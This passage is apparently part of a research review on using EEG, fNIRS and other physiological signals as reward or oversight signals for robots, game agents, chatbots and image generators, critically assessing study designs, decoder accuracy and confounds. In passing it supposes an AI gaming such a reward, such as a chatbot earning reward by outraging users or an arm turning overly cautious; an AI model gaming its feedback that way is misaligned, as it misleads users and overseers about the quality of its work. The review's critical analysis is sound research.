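Lisa Feldman Barrett, who co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the review of faces, developed a theory of emotion that predicts this kind of variability. The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued instead that distinct bodily patterns exist but that laboratory methods are often too weak to bring them out. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of inducing emotion did not explain the variation between studies. However, all the studies they analysed took place in laboratories, so they can't rule out clearer patterns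 in stronger emotions outside the laboratory. As with frontal asymmetry, such patterns would help a feedback system very little, because most reactions to an AI system are mild.

*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes more moderate theories, in which each emotion has a typical bodily pattern that many, but not all, instances share. Such a pattern could be useful for feedback if it were common enough, just as a symptom can help a doctor without being present in every patient.

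Others object to the usual list of six emotions. *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared in the same journal as the review by Barrett and colleagues, argues for replacing it with a much more detailed map. Dacher Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen develop this idea in a paper that Hume AI lists among its research, reporting more than 20 kinds of emotion that often blend together. Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells software that analyses people's voices, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim. A finer list would help a feedback system only if the added categories separated approval from disapproval. Laughter, for example, can be a response to a good joke or to a chatbot's ridiculous mistake.

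Some newer evidence does favour distinct patterns. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, researchers showed healthy older adults short film clips meant to produce five emotions. They looked for recurring combinations of bodily signals without using information about which clip was playing, and found that some combinations occurred more often during certain clips. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or other order effects could have contributed.

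A classifier trained on emotion labels can succeed for the wrong reason, so analyses that don't use labels matter here. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* explains that researchers typically choose films or stories that make the emotions as different as possible. A classifier may then learn what distinguishes those materials. Siegel and colleagues also had an algorithm group their cases without labels, and the groups hardly matched the emotions (the overlap was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). A decoder trained on a few obviously good and obviously bad AI outputs could have the same problem.

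### The brain's response to good and bad outcomes

The reward positivity is more closely connected to whether an outcome is good. About a quarter of a second after people learn the result of a gamble, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp is more positive if they won than if they didn't. Researchers originally described this difference as an extra negative response to bad outcomes and called it the feedback-related negativity. If researchers measure it by subtracting one response from the other, the two names refer to the same difference with opposite signs. An influential theory explains the difference as a sign of prediction error, meaning how much better or worse an outcome is than expected.

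In 2005, Greg Hajcak and colleagues published an experiment with 17 people that seemed to contradict this theory. The early brain response differed between wins and non-wins by about the same amount whether or not people expected the outcome. A later response, the P300, was larger for surprising outcomes but did not depend on whether they were good. The researchers concluded that the brain first registers whether an outcome is good and then how surprising it is. If they were right, the early response would be a fairly pure signal of good and bad.

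*Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 370 people in 13 laboratories across seven countries. In each of 240 rounds, participants saw how many of four doors hid a prize (one, two or three) and picked a door. Half a second later, they saw a plus sign if they had won a few cents or a circle if they had won nothing. The computer had fixed the results in advance.

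The reward positivity differed greatly between wins and non-wins, and the P300 was again larger for surprising outcomes, significantly so in all 13 laboratories. The two null results from 2005 did not replicate. The P300 was larger for wins than for non-wins, significantly so in 11 laboratories, and the reward positivity did depend on expectation, averaging 9.7 microvolts for unexpected outcomes and 7.6 for expected ones. The effect of expectation went in the same direction in all 13 laboratories but was significant in only 4 of them individually. Paul and colleagues think the original experiment was probably too small to detect it.

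The new result for the P300 is somewhat less secure. The P300 overlaps in time with the earlier response, so Paul and colleagues also used a statistical method to separate the two. The component that best matched the P300 responded to surprise but not to winning, while two later components differed between wins and non-wins. The effect of winning on the earlier response remained after the separation.

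The dependence on expectation is a serious complication for feedback on AI systems. A person who expects good answers would probably respond less strongly to each one, so a dependable system could receive a smaller reward per good answer than an erratic one that occasionally surprises its user. A developer could try to correct for this, but would need to know what the user expected each time.

The negative response also depends on the kind of failure. In *Distinct Neural Signatures of Outcome Monitoring After Selection and Execution Errors*, Mushtaq, McDougle and colleagues had 29 people reach for one of three targets to win money. Participants could fail because they had chosen the wrong target or because their hand seemed to miss the right one. The negative response was larger after an apparent miss, although both failures cost them the same reward. These were the participants' own errors,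 so it is unclear whether the difference would carry over to someone watching an AI system. If it did, a good plan carried out badly could produce a larger negative response than a bad plan.

The gambling task also makes the signal unusually easy to find. A plus sign or a circle shows people the result at a known moment, so researchers can align their recordings to it. But someone reading an answer may need half a page to realise that it is wrong, and researchers have no record of when that happens.

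### From a dependable average to one response

Among the 263 people for whom Paul and colleagues could measure wins and non-wins separately in every condition, voltage at a frontal electrode averaged 6.2 microvolts higher after wins than after non-wins. If this difference followed a bell curve across people, the published statistics imply that about 92% of them would have higher voltage after wins. That is far better than frontal asymmetry, for which an effect small enough that CoScience could have missed it would go in the expected direction in only about 54% of people.

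But each person's score is an average over many rounds, and a single response is much noisier. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in a single response has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. A decoder calibrated to this person's average response to each kind of outcome, with its cutoff halfway between those averages, would classify about 62% of single responses correctly. Averaging eight responses to the same kind of outcome would reduce the noise to about 3.5 microvolts and raise the accuracy to about 81%.

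In their stricter analyses, Paul and colleagues required at least eight usable rounds per condition, because earlier research had found good internal consistency from that point on. Researchers can average as many wins as they like in a gambling task because all wins are alike, but they can't do the same with an AI system's answers, which are all different. A decoder that combines many electrodes could do better than a single voltage, but it would still have to separate the brain's response to one answer from the noise.

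Some people lack a measurable response even after averaging. Paul and colleagues could not find a peak in the averaged recordings for 66 of 370 participants in at least one condition, and for 108 when they analysed wins and non-wins separately. This is partly due to the scoring method, since the alternative of measuring average voltage over a fixed period doesn't require a peak. Still, many individual recordings were hard to score even though the group result was highly consistent.

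The table below compares these signals with frontal asymmetry. Its consistency figures can't be used to rank the signals because they measure different things. The asymmetry figures measure how stable people's scores are relative to each other, while the heart rate and skin conductance figures measure how closely results agree across studies.

| Signal | Best-supported meaning | Consistency | Main confounds |
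|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal alpha asymmetry | None established | ICC of about 0.55 to 0.60 over months | Eye movements, choice of electrodes and formula |
| Heart rate | Demands on the body | Rises in most emotions, by amounts that differ widely between studies | Movement, preparing to act |
| Heart rate variability | Parasympathetic control of the heart | No significant change in any of five emotions | Breathing, movement |
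| Skin conductance responses | Arousal | Similar rise in all five emotions; about 20% of people rarely respond | Temperature, getting used to a situation |
| Pupil size | Arousal | Not covered by Siegel and colleagues | Light, mental effort |
| Facial muscle activity | Pleasantness | Not covered by Siegel and colleagues | Talking, concentration, social signals |
| Visible expression | Emotion, weakly | Expected expression in about 19% of emotional events | Company, politeness, culture |
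| Reward positivity | An outcome that is good or better than expected | Good when averaged over at least eight responses | Expectation, type of error, unclear timing |

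## Experiments that train agents on brain responses to errors

Researchers have tried to use error-related potentials as a reward more often than any other brain response. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* traces the idea to a 2007 experiment by Ricardo Chavarriaga and colleagues. Three people watched a cursor that moved the wrong way 20% of the time. A decoder recognised the errors from single responses with an average accuracy of 76%. A program then learned the right direction in about 40 trials by making a movement less likely after each decoded error.

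Chavarriaga and colleagues recorded the EEG first and ran the learning program on the recordings afterwards, so the cursor did not learn while anyone was watching it. Many later studies do the same. This limits what they can show about oversight, because a recording can't include people's reactions to what an agent (a program or robot that learns by acting) does after the recording was made.

### From one movement to one reward

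When someone does watch a learning agent, the agent makes a move and the person sees it. The system cuts out a window of EEG, often about one or two seconds long, that starts around the time of the move. From this window, a decoder estimates the probability *p* that the person perceived an error. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turn the estimate into a reward with this formula:

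total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

The task reward comes from the environment, for instance when a robot finishes its job or hits something, and α sets how much the brain response counts. Suppose a robot arm swings close to a bottle and the decoder puts the probability of an error response at 0.80. With α = 0.3, the brain term is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.80), or −0.09. If the arm has neither finished nor hit anything, the task reward is zero and the total reward is −0.09, so the learning algorithm makes that swing slightly less likely. A probability of 0.20 would make the brain term 0.09, and a probability of 0.50, which means the decoder is completely unsure, would make it zero.

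The brain term is useful because task rewards are often rare. An arm that moves at random may never place a can on its target, and until it does, the task reward does not show which movements helped.

### Learning from people who are watching

The clearest early demonstration with a live observer came in 2017, when researchers in Germany trained a robot arm to learn what three hand gestures meant. A person made a gesture, the robot moved left, right or forward, and the person's EEG supplied the only reward. Seven people took part with a simulated robot and seven with a real one. The EEG decoder's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct moves) was 91% in the simulation and 90% with the real robot.

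The simulated robot made about 10 mistakes in 90 moves and the real one about 5 in 60, whereas a robot choosing at random among three movements would be wrong two-thirds of the time. But the researchers had first trained the learning program on a few gestures with perfect feedback. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a follow-up in which the robot made errors in about 10% of its moves with similar pretraining and about 30% without it. The robot still learned a good deal from brain responses alone, but much more slowly.

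With the real robot, people chose their own gestures, so their intentions determined which movements were errors. This is closer to approval than most experiments get. The decoder had learned from errors the researchers programmed, but it also worked on errors defined by the person.

The same review describes a larger live experiment from 2015 by Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues. Twelve people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot learn to reach a target the researchers had chosen. Although the decoder was right only about 73.5% of the time, the devices reached about 12 targets per run, compared with about 2 for random movement. The decoder also worked for two targets that had not appeared during its calibration.

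Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted to reduce how long people have to watch. Five people watched an agent play three simple games on a grid, making one move every 1.5 seconds. In the main method, people watched 10 or 20 games before the agent began to learn. The decoder labelled every move in those games, and a model used the labels to estimate how good each possible move was. These estimates became an extra reward with a weight that shrank as training went on:

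weight = 3 × e^(−games played ÷ 80)

The weight starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. The brain responses therefore guide the agent's early search, and the game's own reward takes over later. With this method, the agent learned a maze 2.25 times as fast as without brain responses.

Xu and colleagues compared this with a version that used a label for every move the agent made while learning. That version needed about 2,070 labels per person, and the main method about 506. At 1.5 seconds per move, 2,070 labels would take 52 minutes, but Xu and colleagues report sessions of less than 15 minutes per game. Stored responses probably supplied at least some of these labels, so this comparison isn't good evidence about live feedback either.

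The study's best result is that a decoder trained on one game can work on another. In the maze game, a decoder trained on the maze itself had an AUC of 0.89, one trained on a game about catching a falling egg had 0.81, and one trained on a third game had only 0.69. A developer may therefore be able to calibrate a decoder on a simple task with known errors and use it on another task, although these tests involved the same people and fairly similar games.

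Xu and colleagues also argue that brain responses are more accurate than button presses. They asked online workers to label the maze agent's moves under the same time pressure. After they excluded workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, the rest correctly labelled 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% and 73% for the EEG decoder. The comparison is biased towards EEG, because the online workers were unsupervised and a missed press apparently counted against them. Most workers said they would need at least 1.5 seconds per move, so button presses might be more accurate in a slower game.

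### Robot arms trained on old recordings

In a July 2025 study, Kim and colleagues at Korea University tried a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They compared three kinds of reward. The sparse reward gave credit only for finishing and penalised collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed guidance based on how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The third added the decoded brain response to the sparse reward.

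Kim and colleagues trained the arm with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) for each kind of reward, and repeated the training with the EEG-based reward for each of 12 people. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts with the sparse reward, 39% with the EEG-based reward and 54% with the dense reward. The researchers call the last two rates comparable. Results varied so much between runs that the gap of 15 percentage points could be chance, but this variation also makes the study weak evidence that the two rewards work equally well.

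The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. The researchers trained it on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, so unlike most decoders in this field, it had to work on someone new. They didn't test it on another day.

The November study by Kim and colleagues used a similar task and the same recordings but trained the arm for longer, 250,000 steps instead of 150,000. It varied the weight of the brain response:

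| Weight (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The best weight raised success by 15 percentage points. If each of these averages comes from 60 runs (12 people with five seeds each), that gain is about twice its standard error. It is also the best of five attempts, so it is suggestive but not convincing. Kim and colleagues' figures show more collisions at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain response, although they write that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

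When the brain response had a weight of 0.5, the arm collided least but also succeeded least. The researchers suggest that too much weight on the brain response makes the arm overly cautious. This seems plausible, because an arm that does little will rarely do anything that looks wrong. In the July study, by contrast, the highest weight tested (0.7) gave the best results. A developer can't take a safe weight from these studies and would have to find one for each task by trial and error.

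The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports the July experiment again with identical results, so it doesn't count as a replication.

#### What the replayed brain responses can mean

The 12 people never saw the arm, because their EEG came from a public dataset that Stefan Ehrlich and Gordon Cheng had recorded for another purpose. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes what appears to be the same dataset. In that experiment, people pressed a key for left, right or up, and a real robot turned its head in that direction or a different one. If it is the same dataset, the error responses were reactions to the robot turning its head the wrong way.

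Neither arm study explains how the researchers matched these recordings to the arm's movements. If they played the recordings in sequence regardless of what the arm did, the brain term couldn't have taught it which moves were good or bad. If they played an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong, a rule in the simulator had already classified the movement as wrong, and the EEG only added noise to that classification. The second possibility fits the results better. The experiments would then show that an arm can learn from a noisy version of a hand-designed reward, but they would provide little evidence about whether people's brains can supply the judgement.

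This also undermines Kim and colleagues' explanation of why, in the July study, the arm trained with EEG took less direct paths than the arm with the dense reward. They say the goal was to follow human preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles, and not to find the shortest path. But recordings of people watching a robot's head contain no preferences about how far an arm should stay from a bottle. The EEG-trained arm's paths were also no more direct than those of the arm with the sparse reward, so a simpler explanation is that it had not learned the task as well as the arm with the dense reward.

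An easy control would be to shuffle the recordings so that the brain responses no longer correspond to good and bad movements, and then train the arm again. If the arm learned just as fast, the benefit would come from something other than the information in the EEG, such as random rewards that make it explore more.

### How accurate the decoder has to be

Kim and colleagues conclude that even moderately accurate decoders can speed up learning. In principle they are right, since random labelling errors shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad behaviour without reversing it. Other experiments, such as one by Lucia Schiatti and colleagues, give some support. They simulated a robot learning routes across a grid, and it learned faster with error responses decoded at 60% accuracy than without them. When eight people then watched the robot, their responses were decoded with about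 60% accuracy, and the robot learned roughly as it had in the simulation.

In 2018, Tian-jian Luo and colleagues trained simulated running, hopping and reaching robots with a decoder that was 70% accurate, and the robots learned poorly. In 2020, Iretiayo Akinola and colleagues tested seven people with a navigating robot but reported results for only the five whose responses they could decode well enough. An average over those five overstates how well the method would work for everyone. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes both experiments.

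The size of the task probably explains part of the disagreement. A cursor on a small grid returns to the same squares many times, so a few wrong labels soon average out. A running robot almost never repeats a posture exactly, so it has to generalise from labels given in similar situations, and it will also carry any pattern in the decoder's mistakes over to new situations.

The task reward also protects some of these agents from a bad decoder. In the methods of Xu and colleagues and of Akinola and colleagues, the brain response mainly guides the early search, and a reward for reaching the goal ultimately determines what the agent learns. This is sensible when a computer can check whether the robot has reached its goal. But developers want human feedback most when nobody can write down such a check, such as for whether an explanation is good or a robot is considerate. There is then no task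 reward to correct the decoder, and a learning curve from a maze is a poor guide to how accurate the decoder would need to be.

### Training on blood flow in the brain

Error-related potentials last less than a second. In a project called NEURO-LOOP, a group at Tufts University has tried a slower signal, measured with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). This technique shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the blood response takes about 5 to 7 seconds to develop. That is too slow to identify a single bad movement, though it might show whether an agent has been doing well or badly over the past few seconds.

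The first reports cover only decoding. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The researchers deliberately made the agents fail and labelled everything after the point of failure as bad. They measured their decoders with the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. In this study, guessing would score 0.50.

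The decoder's F1 score was between 0.61 and 0.72, depending on the task, for people whose data had been used to train it. For new people the score was between 0.44 and 0.54, so the decoder was essentially guessing. Giving it about a fifth of a new person's data raised the score to between 0.52 and 0.57. In an earlier report on the project, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) found that most decoders also transferred poorly from one task to another.

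The scores for familiar people may also be too high. The decoders used windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows contained mostly the same data. If neighbouring windows were in both the training data and the test data, a decoder could score well by recognising a stretch of recording. This is a real concern because models that predicted how far an action was from the best one explained about 80% of the variation for familiar people, but much less for a new person. In the one condition where calibration helped enough to be useful, they explained 1% for a new person before calibration and 23% after.

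The group trained an agent for the first time in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), using recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot arm. The new agent first learned from the recorded movements and the decoded brain responses, then continued by trial and error without any brain data, and nobody watched it during either stage.

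The researchers compared three ways of using the decoded response:

- They added it to the reward, which gave little or no improvement.
- They used it to decide which recorded movements the agent should study more often, which gave a modest improvement.
- They used it to adjust the agent's Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. This worked best, both alone and combined with the other two.

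The most obvious method, adding brain responses to the reward, failed here, even though most other studies use it. One reason may be that the agent already used hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the object ended up. This eases the problem of rare rewards, so an additional reward would help less. By contrast, the July arm study compared its EEG reward with a sparse reward under which the arm never learned the task, so almost any useful hint would have looked good by comparison.

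Santaniello and colleagues included a control that the arm studies lack. They deliberately flipped some of the decoder's labels, and the more they flipped, the closer the agent's performance came to the baseline, so the correct labels contributed to the improvement. The brain data helped if the agent received them at the beginning or when it was succeeding about 20% of the time, but not later. Such a signal is therefore of limited use for overseeing AI systems that are already good at their work.

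The labels are also a problem, because they counted an action as good if near-optimal robot controllers would have done something similar. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the people watching may not have agreed with the labels. They also say that the method still needs to be compared with other kinds of human feedback.

### Who watched, and who decided what was wrong

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* relies even less on a human observer, because it trains a simulated driver on predicted brain responses. The predictions are based on recordings of 20 people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. The researchers subtract the predicted probability of a strong response from the simulated driver's reward, so a scene with a probability of 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.7 points. The driver learned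 to avoid collisions better. But the people were reacting to another car's braking while they drove, and they never saw or judged the trained driver.

The studies differ in who supplied the signal and who decided what counted as an error:

| Study | Source of the brain signal | What counted as an error | Decoding tested on new people or days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture experiment, 2017 | People watching the robot as it learned | Programmed errors in calibration, then mismatches with people's own gestures | Neither |
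| Xu and colleagues | Mostly recordings made before training | Moves that were not the best ones in the game | New games, same people |
| Kim and colleagues, July 2025 | Old recordings of people with a different robot | The other robot's failure to follow a command | New people, not new days |
| Kim and colleagues, November 2025 | The same recordings | The same failures | New people, not new days |
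| *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling* | Predictions from recordings of drivers | No errors, only strong responses to sudden braking | Neither |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | Recordings of people with a similar agent | Departures from near-optimal actions | Near chance on new people in the 2025 test |

Only the gesture experiment combined a live observer with errors that depended on what the observer wanted. It was also one of the smallest studies and had the simplest task.

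Tests over several days are rare. In 2014, Scott Roset and colleagues trained a system in four sessions on different days with one healthy person and one person with a spinal cord injury. The system predicted from the EEG whether the person wanted to open or close a hand, and used the person's error responses to correct its predictions. It improved from session to session until it was right almost as often as the error decoder, which was 68.8% accurate for the healthy person and 64.2% for the patient. This is encouraging, but results from two people can't show how often a decoder would keep working for a week without recalibration.

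### Correcting a robot in real time

An error response can also serve as an oversight signal, stopping or reversing an action without training anything. The person watches the actual robot, which avoids the problem of replayed recordings. In 2017, Andrés Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had a robot arm choose between two places to put an object. If the decoder detected an error response, the arm switched to the other place. If the decoder was wrong and the arm switched away from the correct place, the person could notice the mistake and produce another error response.

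Whether such a system helps depends on how accurate the robot already is. Suppose a robot chooses between two options and switches when a decoder signals an error. If the decoder is right 75% of the time, both when the robot is right and when it is wrong, the robot's final choice will be right 75% of the time, however accurate it was before. A robot that chooses at random would improve from 50% to 75%, but one that was right 95% of the time would get worse, because the decoder would reverse a quarter of its correct choices. If the decoder still caught 75% of the second robot's mistakes, it would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 4% of correct choices to improve the robot's accuracy.

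Experience with typing systems fits this calculation. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a brain-controlled speller that deleted a letter whenever it detected an error response. The researchers found no improvement and blamed the decoder's low accuracy. Another group reported that false alarms affected its speller's performance.

When a robot has more than two options, an error response shows that something is wrong but not what the robot should do instead. The robot can undo the action, try its second choice or ask the person. Pausing is usually the least disruptive reaction to a false alarm. In a preliminary test with one person, a mobile robot stopped for a second after each detected error and then chose a new target. It recovered from false alarms and reached its goal in 60 seconds on one run and 121 seconds on the other.

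Delay limits all of these systems. The brain response begins only after the person has seen the mistake, and the decoder then has to wait for the rest of its EEG window to be recorded. A robot arm can usually put an object back, but a car can't undo a collision. A semi-autonomous wheelchair avoids this problem by proposing each action and waiting until the user accepts it, so the delay makes it slower but not less safe.

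### Errors that nobody notices, and surprises that aren't errors

An error response can't reveal an error that the observer doesn't recognize. The positive swing after the initial dip seems to depend on whether the person is aware of the error, and it can be missing from individual trials. If an observer believes that a harmful action is correct, better electrodes or decoders won't help, because there is no perceived error to decode.

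Some of the simple errors in the maze experiment were harder to detect than others. Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised 77% of wrong moves and 72% of cases where the agent stayed where it was when it should have moved. Nine of the ten errors it recognised best were wrong moves. The difference is small, but it could matter more outside a maze. When a medical assistant fails to mention a drug interaction, for example, the observer has nothing to react to.

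Observers also have to pay attention. Participants in the fNIRS study by Santaniello and colleagues called watching the lander and the bird "boring", even though sessions lasted only a few minutes. The driving study excluded 12 of its 32 recruits because of motion sickness or insufficient engagement, and it discarded trials in which the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead. These exclusions are reasonable for getting clean brain responses, but they remove the lapses in attention that would cause trouble in a real system.

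Even when people notice an error, their brain response may not show how serious it is. Iturrate and colleagues told four people to treat some of a robot's mistakes as small and others as large. The decoder separated errors from correct actions with 80% accuracy but couldn't separate large errors from small ones. An earlier test with two people had been somewhat more successful at this. An agent penalised as much for a slightly crooked placement as for a dropped glass would have little reason to take extra care with the glass.

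Surprise causes the opposite problem, because it can produce a response without any error. The P300, which grows with surprise, overlaps with the error response, and *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* notes that surprising events can produce a similar wave even when they are unrelated to the task. If a robot finds an unusual but better route, its observer may be surprised, and a decoder that reacts to the surprise would penalise the robot before the observer has had time to appreciate the route.

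The usual calibration makes it hard to tell whether a decoder detects errors or surprise. Researchers typically program errors into 20% to 30% of trials, so a decoder can succeed by detecting either the error or its rarity. Roset and colleagues made half of the trials errors, and people watching the robot arm in the NEURO-LOOP recordings saw good and bad actions about equally often, so errors were not rare in either case. A stricter test would also include rare actions that are correct. If the decoder called those errors, it would be responding at least partly to surprise.

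An agent also makes fewer mistakes as it learns. At first it makes so many that its observer comes to expect them. If error responses depend on expectation, as the reward positivity does, they will be weaker when the agent has most to learn. Later, mistakes become rare and easier to detect, but other unusual events also become easier to detect. A decoder calibrated at one stage may therefore be less accurate at another, even with the same person on the same day.

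Researchers can at least ask observers what they noticed. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button whenever they thought it had gone against a visual cue. The labels came from these presses, so errors that nobody noticed were not labeled as errors. Such labels fit the brain response better than labels based on what the agent actually did. But the experimenters still decided that going against the cue was wrong. A decoder trained this way might also partly detect the preparation to press a button, which would be absent in someone who is only watching.

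## Experiments that steer language and image models with brain and eye signals

Language and image models depend more on human feedback than cursor and maze tasks do, but people's reactions to the models' output are harder to decode, because an answer can contain hundreds of words and a reader may react to any of them. Much of the research so far tests only whether reactions to text and pictures can be decoded, without using them to change what a model produces.

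### Moral and factual judgements of single words

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, recorded EEG from 13 people as they read statements one word at a time. In the moral task, participants watched 16 short news clips on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, and read ten statements after each clip. The researchers had written the statements but presented them as YouTube comments by strangers. The last word of each statement always determined its meaning. After a clip about women in Iran, the researchers expected participants to agree with "Women in Iran deserve more independence" and to disagree with "Iranian women not covering their heads should be imprisoned."

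Gherman and Zander knew which answers to expect because they had selected readers whose questionnaire answers showed egalitarian views. The readers also pressed a key for "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain" after each statement, and the researchers dropped the 11% of trials in which they didn't give the expected answer. In a separate task, the same readers judged simple factual statements, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." The researchers trained decoders for each person on the voltages between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after a word appeared. A decoder that guessed at random would be right half the time.

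| What the decoder had to tell apart | Average accuracy | People above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged and neutral words | 78% | 13 of 13 |
| False and true factual statements | 66% | 12 of 13 |
| Moral disagreement and agreement | Chance level | 1 of 13 |

If all 13 decoders for moral agreement performed at chance, at least one would still pass a 5% significance threshold about half the time. The experiment could have missed a weak signal, since each person supplied only about 115 training trials and accuracy had to reach roughly 58% to count as above chance. But a decoder that weak would be of little use. In a 2023 thesis cited by Gherman and Zander, Andreessen also could not separate the two judgements in single responses from older experiments, including one in which Christian readers judged statements about euthanasia.

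A decoder could have reached the 78% for morally charged words just by recognising the end of a sentence or a word that carries more meaning, as Gherman and Zander acknowledge. These words always came at the end of a statement, after a cross on the screen, and gave the statement its meaning, while the neutral words, such as "should" and "idea", came earlier. The other two comparisons are fairer because both kinds of word came last. Only the factual comparison succeeded, and its accuracy fell when the researchers tested the decoders on the 20% of the data they had set aside.

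Even if the 78% does reflect moral salience, the signal would make a poor reward, because it shows that something matters to the reader but not whether the reader approves of it. A chatbot rewarded for producing the signal could get as much reward by outraging people as by saying something they believe in. If it were penalised instead, it would learn to avoid moral subjects, even when a user wants help with discrimination at work.

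Some uses don't require the EEG signal to show whether a reaction is positive or negative. Gherman and Zander suggest that a chatbot could learn which topics are sensitive for a user and change its tone. A system could also ask for an explicit judgement whenever the signal appears, or use the signal to find the sentence that prompted a thumbs-down, since the rating already shows that the reaction was negative. The experiment tested none of these uses.

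The decoder for factual errors does give a direction, but almost any adult could check the statements used. With a real chatbot, it would, like other error decoders, miss errors that nobody notices and raise false alarms when errors are rare.

### From cursor jumps to spoken dialogue

When researchers show a sentence one word at a time, they know exactly when a reader sees the decisive word. Ordinary conversation is less controlled, and Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested whether a decoder trained on a simple visual task would work in that setting. Their agreement decoder, trained on a cursor's jumps around a grid, classified those jumps with 67.4% accuracy in one person and 64.1% in another, where anything above 56.2% counted as better than chance. Both people then heard a conversational AI complete 60 sentences with more or less fitting words, and the researchers calculated the decoder's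 output 50 times a second.

The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the dialogue without clear responses to the target words. It also fluctuated when the researchers ran the decoder continuously over the cursor recordings used to train it. They did not analyse the agreement results from the dialogue further.

Mihić Zidar and colleagues propose two causes. First, the decoder had learned only from the moments just after a jump, so it had no examples of EEG from times when nothing relevant was happening. Continuous use would require some other way to find the relevant moments. Second, the two kinds of agreement differ, because a cursor moves either towards its target or away from it, whereas how well a word fits is a matter of degree and depends on meaning, grammar and context.

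The fluctuations in the cursor recordings suggest that timing was the problem, because those recordings had no mismatch. To test for a mismatch, the researchers would need to score the decoder only at the target words, whose times they knew, but the result might still be unclear with so few sentences. If a third of the sentences had fitting endings and a third had ill-fitting ones, each person heard 40 sentences of these two kinds in total. A decoder with 65% accuracy would classify 26 of them correctly on average, which is the minimum for significance in a one-sided test. Even if the decoder transferred with no loss of accuracy, it would have only a slightly better than even chance of passing the test in one person.

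An eye tracker could help with timing for written text by recording when the reader looks at each word. The Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (2026) lists a study by Michael Wimmer that uses this approach in augmented reality, which overlays digital information on a view of the real world. When people looked at information that did not match the object in front of them, their EEG showed a response typical of mismatched meanings. A chatbot would have to detect such a response from a single glance.

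Mihić Zidar and colleagues had more success with mental workload, perhaps because it lasts for many seconds and doesn't depend on exact timing. They trained decoders on two other people doing mental arithmetic, then applied them during a spelling contest run by an AI. Decoded workload tended to rise over the ten rounds, and the rise was significant in one person. But the words got harder as the contest went on, so tiredness or a gradual change in the recording could have produced the same trend. High workload also doesn't necessarily mean disapproval, since a student may want a demanding explanation. Workload seems better suited to adjusting difficulty, much as the EEG-based tutor NeuroChat responds to engagement.

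Germany has invested heavily in this research despite the early results. Cyberagentur, the federal agency for innovation in cybersecurity, lists a budget of 29.85 million euros over 48 months for a project called NAFAS (Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems) on its page *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)*. The contractor is Zander Laboratories, which employed Gherman and Zander. According to Fraunhofer IDMT's *NAFAS*, one aim is for AI to learn skills and understand human values directly from the brain.

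By April 2026, NAFAS had completed its first phase, which covered data collection, decoders that work without lengthy setup, and mobile hardware. It is due to produce four demonstrators for safety-critical uses. The conference programme also describes a separate system that turns a human observer's brain responses into verbal corrections for a robot, but its demonstration used synthetic brain signals. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large general-purpose models directly on brain data. The funding and proposals show that some people take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that anyone can decode values.

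### Satisfaction with generated pictures

Zhang and colleagues' image system uses the decoded EEG signal to change what a model produces. Its decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied viewers 80.7% of the time, the best published accuracy of these EEG studies, and performed clearly above chance for all ten volunteers. Accuracy was highest between one and two seconds before the button press, so the decoder probably wasn't just detecting preparation to move a finger.

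#### What the 80.7% covers

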